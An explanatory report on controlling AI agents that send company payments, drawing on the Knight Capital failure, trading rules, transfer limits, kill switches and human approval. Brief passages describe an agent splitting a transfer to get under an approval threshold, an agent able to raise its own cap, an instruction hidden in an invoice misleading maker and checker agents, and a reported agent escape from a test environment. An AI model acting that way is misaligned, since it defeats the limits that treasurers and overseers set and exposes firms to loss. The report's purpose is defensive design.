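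Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had a failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had to update its order router, the program that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, before the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg, so if someone switched it on, it would keep sending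 orders after the customer's order was filled.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

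Knight had chances to catch the error. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The main monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

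While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's new code worked, but the company left the old version running on one server, so a more careful approval of the new code would not have prevented the disaster. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have done so by revealing the missed server. The manufacturer could make the same mistake if it updated its agent's prompt at headquarters but left the old prompt running in one subsidiary.

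In Knight's earlier reviews, compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data, Knight corrected the system involved without considering whether other systems could also send bad orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it released new code. The case was the SEC's first under its market access rule, according to the SEC's announcement.

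### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. They must have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that these controls are necessary whether a trader types the order or a computer generates it.

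The broker must keep the controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks, so even an affiliated company cannot adjust them. A broker may use a vendor's software, but it has to investigate whether the software works rather than take the vendor's word. It should also be ready to show why it chose a particular threshold. The equivalent for the manufacturer is that only its own staff, not the company that sold it the agent, can set or raise the $250,000 cap.

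The rule also makes the broker's chief executive responsible for the controls. Every year the broker must review their effectiveness under written procedures, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). Because the certification covers the controls rather than individual orders, someone can take the same kind of responsibility for payments no one reviews.

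Knight's certificate shows that a signature can provide little assurance. Its chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, the document stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, and the chief executive did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, all of whom believed that Knight complied. The certificate could be only as reliable as the reviews behind it. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, now prompts them to consider how they use tests of their controls to support the annual certificate.

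The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets more detailed rules for sign-off at investment firms that trade by algorithm. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must test algorithms in an environment separate from its live systems and, before they go live, set limits on the number, price and value of orders. For each material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

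Each year the firm's risk management function validates the algorithms and the approval process and writes a report. Internal audit then checks the report, and senior management approves it. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules. A designated person must authorise the deployment of any algorithm that leads to the execution of orders, but not one that only suggests trades.

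In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects a firm's trading, risk and compliance functions to set trading limits together, with support from IT. It adds that traders should not be able to override a *hard block*, a limit that stops an order outright, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit.

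In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, then dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and prices fell sharply across Europe. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

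These rules did not prevent every failure. Knight broke the SEC's rule a year after it took effect, and ESMA found in a 2024 review that European firms' practices still diverged and were "not always robust". But the rules identified who should have done what, and they let the SEC hold Knight responsible for the missing controls as well as the trades.

### A sign-off for payment logic

No rule prescribes a comparable sequence for a manufacturer's payments, but the trading rules adapt fairly easily. For the invoice agent, the business owner is the head of accounts payable, whose department wants the agent and will have to explain its payments to suppliers. The owner starts by writing down what the agent is for, which might be to pay undisputed invoices from existing suppliers, in dollars, up to $250,000 each. As in the OCC's framework, the owner should also specify in that statement when a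 person has to step in, such as when an invoice does not match its purchase order.

A developer then builds the agent in a test environment with no connection to a bank. The developer hands over the software with a record of every part in the table above, including the exact wording of the prompt, the model version and the list of tools. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the live agent is the one the others approved.

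Next, an independent reviewer tests that exact version and tries to make it send incorrect payments. The reviewer should not have built the agent or report to the person who wants it. ESMA requires similar independence of the staff who monitor trading. It does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it considers that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them. By the same reasoning, neither the manufacturer's software team nor a colleague in accounts payable should review the agent. The manufacturer's risk function or an outside firm could review it. Internal audit should not take part in the approval, because it will later have to judge whether the approval was sound. The reviewer reports how often the agent made mistakes, how large they were and what the tests did not cover.

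With those results, the treasurer approves the limits. The $250,000 cap keeps the possible loss within the board's ceiling as long as staff can stop the agent in ten minutes. If the reviewer found more misread amounts than expected, the treasurer could cut the cap to $50,000, which would reduce the possible loss from $2.5 million to $500,000. Someone in payments control who does not work for the developer enters the cap in the payment system, where neither the agent nor the developer can change it. FINRA asks brokers whether they use automated controls to reverse temporary increases in credit limits. The manufacturer could use a similar control to restore the usual cap after raising it for the year-end rush.

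Finally, someone who neither built nor tested the agent releases it. This person confirms that the version on every machine matches the tested one and that old versions can no longer run, and a second technician repeats the check. Software can compare the versions by computing a short code from each file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The agent should start with low limits and close monitoring, as the European Commission recommends for trading algorithms.

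The table shows one way to divide the decisions among the manufacturer's staff.

| Decision | Proposes | Reviews | Approves | May veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted payments | Head of accounts payable | Risk function | Chief financial officer | Treasurer |
| Code, prompt and model version | Developer | Independent reviewer | Head of accounts payable | Independent reviewer |
| Transfer limits | Head of accounts payable | Risk function | Treasurer, within the board's ceiling | Risk function |
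| New tool or data feed | Head of accounts payable | Independent reviewer and IT security | Treasurer | IT security |
| Release | Developer | Second technician | Release manager | Payments control |
| Stopping the agent or lowering a limit | Anyone on duty | Risk function, afterwards | Person on duty | Nobody |

Whether the reviewer should have a veto is debatable. A department that has already announced its savings may ignore a reviewer who can only advise. But if the reviewer has a veto, everyone may blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, and the head of accounts payable can say that the agent passed its tests. The better compromise is to let the reviewer block a release but still require the owner's consent. The chief financial officer can overrule the block in writing but must tell the audit committee, so that somebody visibly accepts the risk.

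Several signatures can also weaken responsibility, because each person assumes that the others checked. Knight collected nine signatures, and its certificate was still defective. Each signer should therefore be accountable for something different. The head of accounts payable is accountable for whether the agent should make these payments at all, the reviewer for the tests, the treasurer for the amount at risk, and the release manager for whether the live version is the tested one. The executive the board named as owner is accountable for whether the process took place.

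A company with four people in its finance department cannot fill all these roles. It should at least make sure that nobody who can change the logic can also approve the change or raise the limits. The owner of a small firm could approve each change personally, hire an outside tester once a year, and give the bank a written limit on the agent's orders that nobody in the office could raise without a new instruction to the bank.

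### Which changes reopen approval

An approval covers only the version that the reviewer tested. If every small correction had to go through all five steps again, staff would soon look for ways around them, so the firm should decide in advance which steps to repeat for each kind of change. ESMA suggests that trading firms consider retesting after changes to an algorithm's decision rules, order execution, scope, risk controls or outside suppliers, and after retraining any machine-learning component.

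For the invoice agent, a new prompt or model version would go back to the reviewer and the head of accounts payable. A higher cap would go to the treasurer, with new calculations. Giving the agent access to the currency dealing system would restart the approval process from the first step, the statement of purpose. A change to the colours on the monitoring screen would only need to be recorded. The developer should not decide how a change is classified, since the developer benefits from a quick answer. Any change not on the agreed list of minor changes should count as major.

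Small changes can also add up, a risk ESMA raises about repeated recalibration. Suppose the agent may pay an invoice that exceeds its purchase order by up to 2%, and accounts payable raises the tolerance by one percentage point each month to clear a backlog. Each increase looks minor, but after six months the tolerance is 8%, and a supplier can overcharge $8,000 on a $100,000 order without anyone seeing it. The reviewer should compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not the one before it.

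Prompts need the same treatment as code. The firm should store each version, have a second person approve every edit, and prevent anyone from typing changes directly into the live system. RTS 6 requires a record of the date, nature, maker and approver of software changes, and the same four facts work equally well for a prompt. An entry might record that on 3 March an accounts payable analyst added a sentence about early-payment discounts, and the department head approved it after a reviewer had tested it on disputed invoices.

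The approval process comes under the most pressure when a fix is urgent. Staff should be able to stop the agent without approval but should need approval to restart it. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and they spread the fault by returning to the old code. A firm that stops its agent and makes payments by hand for a day can test a fix properly. It should also test reverting to the previous version before it needs to do so.

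### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Power Peg failed the same way every time it ran, so a test in 2005 could have revealed the fault. An AI agent, however, may read an invoice correctly one day and misread an identical one the next. If it makes a serious error once in 10,000 invoices, a test on 1,000 invoices has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The tester would need about 30,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. The person who signs is therefore accepting an estimated error rate, and needs to see the estimate, its uncertainty and the largest loss a single error could cause. Trading has a milder version of this problem, and ESMA now tells firms setting their order limits to consider whether the signals behind the orders come from "non-deterministic" technology, including generative AI.

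A second difficulty is that a firm usually cannot inspect what changed inside a vendor's language model, although it can switch off an agent that relies on one. RTS 6 requires a firm to know enough about bought software to meet its obligations, and ESMA wants firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version until the vendor retires it. The firm should choose that option, record the retirement date and test the replacement before then. According to National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material model changes. If a vendor will promise neither a fixed version nor notice, the treasurer cannot rely on earlier tests and should set limits as if the agent were new.

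Payments differ from trades in ways that matter to whoever sets those limits. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and it lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A company that pays a fraudster can lose the whole amount. But most invoices can wait an hour, while a trading firm may lose an opportunity by waiting a second, so the manufacturer can use slower checks than a trading firm would accept.

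The trading rules also assume that people write the software. RTS 6 requires a record of "the person that has made the change", and FINRA requires the people chiefly responsible for designing or significantly modifying stock-trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which involves an exam. But a developer may now ask an AI coding tool for a change and accept the result with little editing. The record should then name both the tool and the developer who submitted its work, and the developer should answer for the code as if they had written it. The OCC took a similar position on its own AI framework, which it prepared with AI's help, stating in a footnote that a person "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

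Even with a named developer, a review is not independent if one model writes the payment code, drafts the tests and checks the results. A misunderstanding in the code can reappear in the tests, so the faulty code passes. The reviewer should write the tests from the owner's statement of purpose, before seeing the code, and include cases the developer did not mention. If the reviewer uses AI, choosing a different model from the one that wrote the code reduces the chance of a shared mistake but does not remove it.

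AI can also produce changes faster than people can read them. If a coding tool proposes 40 changes a day and each takes half an hour to review properly, the reviewer has 20 hours of work a day and will start approving changes unread. The firm can reduce the load by releasing payment logic on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a month, and by keeping the code that enforces the limits short enough for one person to read in full. It should also prevent the payment agent, and any coding tool the agent can call, from changing the agent's live prompt, code or permissions. An agent that could raise its own cap from $250,000 to $2.5 million would be both maker and checker, even if people had carefully approved the version that went live.

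## How much may the system transfer on its own?

The table in a firm's delegation policy, often called a *delegation matrix*, usually needs only three entries for a staff member: the role, the largest amount and the type of payment.

The row for the manufacturer's invoice agent must also state what the firm would take for granted in a person. The figures below are invented, and the treasurer still holds the authority.

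| Limit | Treasury manager | Treasurer, acting through the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per transfer | $2 million | $250,000 |
| Cumulative amount | Not written down | $5 million in any 24 hours; $500,000 per supplier in any seven days |
| Number per hour | Not written down | 40, at least 90 seconds apart |
| Approved recipients | Any supplier | Suppliers already on the list, at the bank account on file |
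| Purpose | Supplier payments | Invoices within 2% of a purchase order |
| Time window | Office hours, in practice | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on business days |
| Expiry | When the manager changes jobs | After six months, unless the treasurer renews it |
| Revocation | By the chief financial officer | By anyone on duty, and automatically after listed events |

The per-transfer limit caps the size of each payment, the cumulative limit caps the total paid in a set period, and the hourly limit caps the number of payments. The list of approved recipients should include account numbers as well as names, because a common fraud keeps the supplier's name but changes the account. The agent should not be able to edit the list.

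Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce, since an agent can label any payment as an invoice payment. A program can verify the label only against a record the agent did not write, such as a purchase order that a buyer entered. The time window restricts transfers to hours when someone can respond to an alert.

The authority lapses on its expiry date unless someone renews it. It can be revoked sooner if a listed event occurs, which might be a new model version, a new tool, a payment that went through above a limit, or the treasurer's departure, after which a successor has to decide whether to extend the authority.

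KPMG's *Your money, their agent*, which is mainly about agents that act for a bank's customers, has a shorter version of the list: what an agent can do, with whom, how fast and how much. It leaves out when the permission ends, which matters more for a system than for an employee, whose departure would prompt someone to cancel it.

### Worst loss before a stop

Three of these limits, together with the time staff need to stop the agent, set the most the firm can lose from one fault:

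Worst loss = the smaller of (cumulative cap) and (amount per transfer × transfers per hour × hours to stop)

The hours run from the first bad payment until no more can leave, so they include the time it takes someone to notice, decide and act. The manufacturer's last two drills took 9 and 31 minutes, but both times apply only when somebody is at work. If the agent has no time window and no cumulative cap, a fault that starts at midnight and runs until staff stop it at 6 a.m. could send out $250,000 × 40 × 6, or $60 million, which is twelve times the board's ceiling.

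With a cap of $5 million a day, the payment system blocks the twenty-first payment, about half an hour after the fault began. The worst loss is $5 million whether staff arrive at six or at noon. When the cap is lower than the loss the other limits would allow before staff arrive, those limits affect only how quickly the money is lost. Halving the amount per transfer to $125,000 would leave the worst loss at $5 million, but it would take an hour to reach.

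The formula can understate the loss if the firm applies the limits carelessly. A daily cap that resets at midnight allows $5 million at 11:15 p.m. and another $5 million soon after midnight, so the table's cap applies "in any 24 hours". A limit of 40 payments an hour still allows all 40 in the first minute, worth $10 million. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, said in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that an agent may take a bad action and then "a thousand more in 20 seconds". A thousand payments of $250,000 would total $250 million, so the payment system needs to enforce a gap between payments as well as an hourly limit.

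A fault can also last longer than the period a cap covers. If the agent slightly overpays many suppliers, nobody may notice for a month, and a daily cap resets every day. A monthly cap helps, but only regular checks of completed payments will find this kind of error.

The treasurer should base the cap on what the business needs. The manufacturer's nine unreviewed systems together sent $68 million to outside payees last quarter, about $1.1 million per working day. A $5 million daily cap for one agent is therefore very loose, even though it matches the board's ceiling. A cap of $2 million would cover most days, and the treasurer could raise it for the year-end rush.

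If the transfer cap is too low, an agent may reach it at 11 a.m. and leave the afternoon's invoices unpaid. If invoices and wages share a cap, many bad invoices could use it up and stop the payroll, so each should have its own cap.

The treasurer should also add together the caps of all systems that could fail at once and compare the total with the ceiling. If four of the nine systems run on one vendor's model and each has a $5 million cap, a single faulty update could cost $20 million. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to assess their exposure across shared providers and infrastructure for much the same reason.

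### How splitting defeats a threshold

Firms often begin with a single rule that a person must approve any transfer above a set amount. The FSB's June 2026 draft gave such a rule as an example, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). On its own, the rule is weak because a large transfer can be split into payments below the limit. If the manufacturer owes a supplier $1.2 million and the limit is $250,000, the agent can settle the debt in under ten minutes with five payments of $240,000, without anyone's approval. A fraudster who controls the agent can split a fraudulent transfer in the same way.

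An agent can split a payment without bad intent. If its goal is to pay every invoice on time and a $1.2 million transfer is refused, it might try smaller amounts because they achieve the goal. According to CNA, the FSB warns in its final report that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The supplier can also split the debt by sending five invoices instead of one.

The remedy for splitting a transfer into smaller payments is to limit their total. Under the table's limit of $500,000 per supplier in any seven days, two payments of $240,000 go through and a third does not. The total has to cover all accounts, agents and payment methods, since KPMG lists among its warning signs "many small transfers just under thresholds", arranged to get around limits on different payment networks. It should also be counted by supplier, because one supplier may have several bank accounts.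 After refusing a payment, the payment system can hold everything else for that supplier until a person has looked at it.

### What the firm can get back

The formula treats every dollar sent as lost, which is right for some payments and far too harsh for others.

| Payment | When it becomes final | What the sender can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep between one company's own accounts | Seconds to a day | All of it, unless another payment has already spent it |
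| ACH, the US batch network for payroll and supplier payments | On settlement, usually the same or next business day | Anything not yet sent to the network; afterwards, certain errors |
| Wire over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank | Nothing by right; the sender can ask |
| Instant payment over RTP or FedNow | Within seconds, at any hour | Nothing by right; the sender can ask |
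| Tokenised bank deposit | Within seconds on most platforms | Whatever the bank's terms allow |
| Stablecoin, a privately issued digital dollar | When the blockchain confirms it | Nothing, unless the payee returns it |

ACH gives the sender the most help. Nacha, the body that writes the network's rules, lets a company reverse a payment that went to the wrong account, for the wrong amount or twice. The company must send the reversal within 24 hours of discovering the mistake, and the reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. If the manufacturer's agent had sent its mistaken $2 million by ACH, the treasurer could have reversed the payment and sent the correct $200,000. But the supplier's bank can return the reversal unpaid if the money is no longer in the account, so a reversal does little against a fraudster who empties the account the same day.

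Instant payment networks cap the size of each payment, and those caps used to limit the loss from a bad transfer. RTP raised its cap to $10 million in February 2025 and FedNow did the same that November, so neither cap protects a firm whose board will accept a loss of at most $5 million.

Whether a mistaken transfer of tokenised money can be reversed depends on who keeps the ledger. A bank that runs its own deposit platform can in principle post a correcting entry when both parties are its customers, and the firm should find out in advance when the bank would do so. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze tokens. Under rules the Federal Reserve proposed in September 2026, a bank subsidiary applying to issue stablecoins would have to show that it has the technology to comply with lawful orders (Arnold & Porter, 2026). That helps a company that has persuaded a court or the police to act, but not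 one that has just sent too much by mistake.

Limits should therefore depend on how hard a payment is to reverse. The treasurer might allow the sweep to move up to $50 million in an evening, let the invoice agent send up to $250,000 at a time by ACH, restrict its instant payments to $25,000 each and $500,000 a day, and leave wires and stablecoins to people. The same six-hour fault could then send at most $500,000 in payments that were immediately final, and staff could cancel or reverse some of the rest. The overall cap must still cover all payment methods together, because an ACH reversal may fail.

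A firm can also delay finality by holding each payment before release. If the hold is longer than the time staff need to stop the agent, they can cancel every bad payment while it is still in the queue. A shorter hold reduces the hours in the formula. For example, a two-hour hold on the uncapped midnight fault would cut the loss from $60 million to $40 million. This works only if someone can spot the fault from the queue. If the firm learns of the fault only when a supplier reports an overpayment, the hold delays that report too and does not reduce the loss.

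### Transfers between companies in a group

A sweep between two accounts of one company is easy to undo, but one between two companies in the same group changes who owns the money, even though it looks identical on a treasury screen. If the manufacturer's agent moves $3 million from a German subsidiary to the American parent, the subsidiary has normally made a loan that its directors must be able to justify to its creditors.

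Lehman Brothers managed the group's cash from New York. When the parent company filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, the main London company could no longer expect money from New York, so it could not pay its debts as they fell due and went into administration the same day.

Each company should therefore authorise the money that leaves it. The parent's board cannot do this for a subsidiary just by giving its own treasurer a limit. The subsidiary's directors can pass a resolution that lets the group treasury instruct the subsidiary's bank, up to a stated amount, for stated purposes and subject to a minimum balance that the agent must leave. The matrix then needs a row for each paying company. Separate authorisation matters most when an agent has a goal such as keeping every subsidiary funded at the lowest cost, because the cheapest solution often treats the group's cash as if it belonged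 to one company.

US banks face legal limits on such transfers to their affiliates, mainly a bank's parent and the companies its parent controls. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act is meant to prevent misuse of a bank's resources through dealings with affiliates and to keep the bank from passing on the benefits of federal support (Federal Reserve, 2021). Regulation W, the detailed rule, limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate, along with certain other dealings, to 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus, which is roughly its regulatory capital plus loan loss reserves. The limit for all affiliates together is 20% (Federal Reserve, *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)*, 2024). PolicyRisk's *Banking Affiliates*, a summary of the statute updated in September 2026, gives the same percentages.

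A bank with $2 billion of capital stock and surplus has limits of $200 million for any one affiliate and $400 million for all affiliates combined. If its treasury agent sends $150 million to a securities affiliate that already owes the bank $80 million, the total is $230 million, which breaks the rule unless an exemption applies. Sending $150 million to each of three affiliates that owe nothing would stay within the limit for each one, but the $450 million total would exceed the combined limit. A limit on single transfers cannot catch either case. The payment system has to add each new transaction to everything outstanding, which is how Regulation W calculates the amount subject to its limits.

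Credit includes lending "on an intraday basis", so an agent that lets an affiliate's account go overdrawn for an hour has extended credit. Intraday credit is exempt from the percentage limits and the collateral rules, but the bank must have procedures to monitor and control it, must have no reason to expect trouble with repayment, and must stop treating it as intraday at the end of its US business day. If an agent lends at 3 p.m. against money due from Singapore overnight, the limits and collateral rules therefore apply to the loan by the evening. The collateral required ranges from 100% of the loan's value in US Treasury securities to 130% in shares or property. Corporate bonds require 120%, so a $100 million loan needs $120 million of them.

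A list of recipients will not catch every covered transaction. If the bank lends to an outside customer who passes the money to an affiliate, the bank generally has to treat the loan as one to the affiliate. The statute also covers derivatives that create credit exposure, so an agent that hedges currencies with an affiliate draws on the same allowance. But two banks that are at least 80% owned by the same company can fund each other outside the percentage limits if the terms are consistent with safe and sound banking.

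When the Federal Reserve introduced the regulation in *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002), it said it expected every bank with affiliates to have its own procedures for complying. A group that runs one funding agent across several banks needs to apply each bank's limits separately and have someone at each bank who can refuse a transfer.

### Keeping the limits outside the agent

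An agent may not follow a limit written in its prompt. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An invoice agent is a much simpler system, but the firm should not have to rely on it to follow instructions.

The safer design puts a second program, the *payment control*, between the agent and the bank. This program is short, uses fixed rules and contains no language model. When the agent writes a payment request, the payment control checks it against the matrix, adds it to the running totals and either passes it on or refuses it. Only the payment control can use the *signing key*, the secret code that produces the company's digital signature. An order with a valid signature will usually bind the company even if nobody approved it, so an agent that held the key could ignore every limit the treasurer had set.

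All copies of the agent must share one set of transfer totals, or two copies, each with a $5 million cap, can send $10 million. If the payment control cannot read the totals, it should refuse the payment. Each request needs a unique reference, which the agent reuses if it gets no reply and tries again, so that the payment control can recognise the duplicate. The firm can also ask its bank to refuse orders above a second, slightly higher limit, in case someone breaks into the payment control.

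The agent needs its own login and access keys, which no person or other agent uses. Chris Ward of Truist told an American Banker conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. If the treasurer lends an agent his or her own login, the bank's records will attribute the agent's payments to the treasurer, and staff cannot cut off the agent without also locking out the treasurer.

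These credentials should give the agent only the access it needs (*least privilege*). The invoice agent can request payments to existing suppliers but cannot add a supplier, see the payroll or create another login. KPMG suggests watching for keys used from unfamiliar places, at impossible times or with wider permissions than anyone granted. A separate login with a fixed time window makes use at impossible times easy to detect.

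Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, speaking at the same conference as Ward, urged banks to send customers' agents through one controlled "choke point". The payment control is a company's equivalent. If it fails, no payments can leave, so the company needs another route for wages and urgent bills. If agents could use that route, it would be the easiest way around the limits, so only people should have access to it, and two of them should approve each payment.

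### Stopping the agent

A *stop control*, often called a kill switch, halts a system's transfers at once. Closing the agent's program is not enough, because payments it has already requested may be waiting in the payment control or at the bank. Staff should block the agent's credentials, set the payment control to refuse its requests, and cancel every instruction the bank has not yet carried out. For payments that have already left, they can call about instant payments and wires first, since the money may still be in the payee's account, and then request ACH reversals within the 24 hours.

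Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for agents that are acting incorrectly among the framework's themes. Such an agent can be harder to notice than one that has crashed, because its payments still arrive and the monitoring screen may look normal. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC also mentions *circuit breakers*, which stop a system automatically when something measurable goes wrong. The manufacturer could set one to trip after three refused payments in an hour, or when the agent's spending by noon is triple the usual amount. A breaker acts in seconds, which reduces the hours in the loss formula, but it reacts only to faults that someone thought to measure.

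American Banker reported in June 2026 that 72% of banks had no kill switches or failure reporting for their AI models.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the agent that funds thirty subsidiaries halts on the morning of payday, some of them may fail to pay wages on time. People hesitate to stop an agent when that could happen, and the delay adds to the loss. The manufacturer should be able to stop one agent, one payment method or one subsidiary's account without stopping the rest, and should keep a current list of the payments that staff must then make by hand.

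### Why a second copy of the model is not a checker

A firm that wants maker-checker control without waiting for a human might have one AI agent prepare each payment and another approve it. If both agents run on the same model, the second approval adds much less protection than it seems to.

The invoice agent seriously misreads one invoice in 10,000, or about two a year. If a checker had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, both would misread the same invoice about once in 100 million, or once in 5,000 years. But something in the invoice often causes the misreading, such as a smudged decimal point or an unusual currency format, and a copy of the same model is likely to misread it too. If the copy repeats half of the first agent's mistakes, about one bad payment a year still gets through. The checker's benefit depends on that fraction, which the firm can estimate only by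 giving both agents the same difficult invoices.

Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

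When one AI agent prepares a transfer and another checks it, deliberate attacks are a more serious problem than accidental errors. An instruction hidden in an invoice can mislead both agents if both read it. The agents may also share a prompt, a supplier list and a developer who can change both agents, which gives one person control over preparing and checking the transfer.

A better checker uses different information from the maker. For example, a fixed rule can compare the payment amount with the purchase order and the account number with the supplier list, without reading the invoice. A second copy of the model is still worth running, because language models vary between attempts and a disagreement is a good reason to hold a payment. But the firm should count the second copy as part of the maker's work and keep the same limits on unreviewed transfers.

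### What agent-payment protocols limit

Protocols for payments by customers' agents already include some of these limits, though mostly for one purchase at a time. In the basic scheme of x402, the payer signs the exact amount, the recipient's address, the payment's validity period and a one-time number that prevents reuse of the signature. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, gives the seller a token instead of the card number. The token has a maximum amount, works for one merchant and expires. Before an agent shops alone under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, the customer signs a *mandate* with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

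These permissions are narrower than the manufacturer's matrix and harder to forge, because other parties to the payment can check a signature or token themselves. A signed x402 payment cannot go to a different recipient or exceed the signed amount. But the signature covers only that payment, and the basic scheme keeps no running total. At the average of 14 cents, a faulty script could spend $140,000 over a million payments, none of which would look unusual. The wallet, the card issuer or the company that runs the agent has to set the cumulative cap and hourly limit and provide a way to stop the agent.

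An account's balance can cap how much an agent transfers, as in Robinhood's separate accounts for agents. If a company gives its agent an account with $50,000 and no overdraft, the agent cannot lose more than that, however many payments it makes, unless an automatic sweep refills the account whenever a payment would otherwise fail.

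## When should a person have to approve a transfer?

Limits cap how much a faulty system can send, but they don't stop wrong payments that fall below them. The invoice agent might pay $90,000 for goods that arrived broken, because the invoice matches the purchase order and the amount is under $250,000. A warehouse manager who had seen the goods would have refused to pay. Requiring a person to approve each transfer would stop some of these payments, but it takes time, and people miss errors too.

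### Three positions

One argument for having a person approve every transfer is that the best time to catch a mistake in an irreversible payment is just before release. An approver may also know something that no system has recorded, such as a rumour that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. Many companies can also afford to check every transfer. The manufacturer's agent paid about 8,000 invoices last quarter, or roughly 125 per working day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take just over four hours a day. At $50 an hour for staff time, that is about $52,000 a year, so preventing a single $1.8 million overpayment would pay for more than thirty years of checking.

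Supporters of having people approve only exceptions reply that reviewers have limited attention. Most invoices look like last month's, and someone who reads 125 of them a day will probably not look hard at the one that needs scrutiny. Software can let the ordinary payments through and send the odd ones to a person who has ten minutes for each and knows why it was flagged. But somebody has to define "odd" in advance, and the $90,000 invoice looks ordinary unless the payment system also has access to the warehouse's record of what arrived.

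The third position is to require no approval for individual transfers and rely on limits and monitoring instead. A daily cap works equally well at any hour, while an approver can release any amount within their authority with one click. Waiting for approval can also do harm, for example when a subsidiary needs money in its account within seconds to pay wages. Companies already run their nightly sweeps without individual approval.

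High volume makes it more attractive to have people approve rules instead of individual transfers. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's June draft accepts that watching agents in real time becomes impractical as they spread, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. One of the draft's case studies describes a large bank where an AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. Staff approve every new rule before it goes live but leave single transactions to the bank's systems, which monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The agent contributed to a fall of over 20% in fraud losses in a year. But a bad fraud rule mostly delays good payments, which the bank can release later, whereas money sent in a bad payment may never be recovered.

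Software developers have moved in the same direction. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had switched from approving actions to watching them, which works in programming partly because a developer can usually undo a bad edit.

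The right position for a firm depends on how often its reviewers catch errors, how many errors its software can flag, and how much each error costs.

### What supervisors advise

The FSB's final report of October 2026 comes closest to having a person approve exceptions. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and CNA reports that the FSB now regards more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The June draft already suggested checkpoints for high-risk actions and tied the degree of oversight to a use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. InfoCom reports that the final text keeps that link and asks firms to define the specific conditions that require approval.

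In its June draft, the FSB also gave examples of controls that a firm could choose for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. One was to require approval from one or two people above a certain value, which is a form of approval by exception. Another was to deny agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute every payment.

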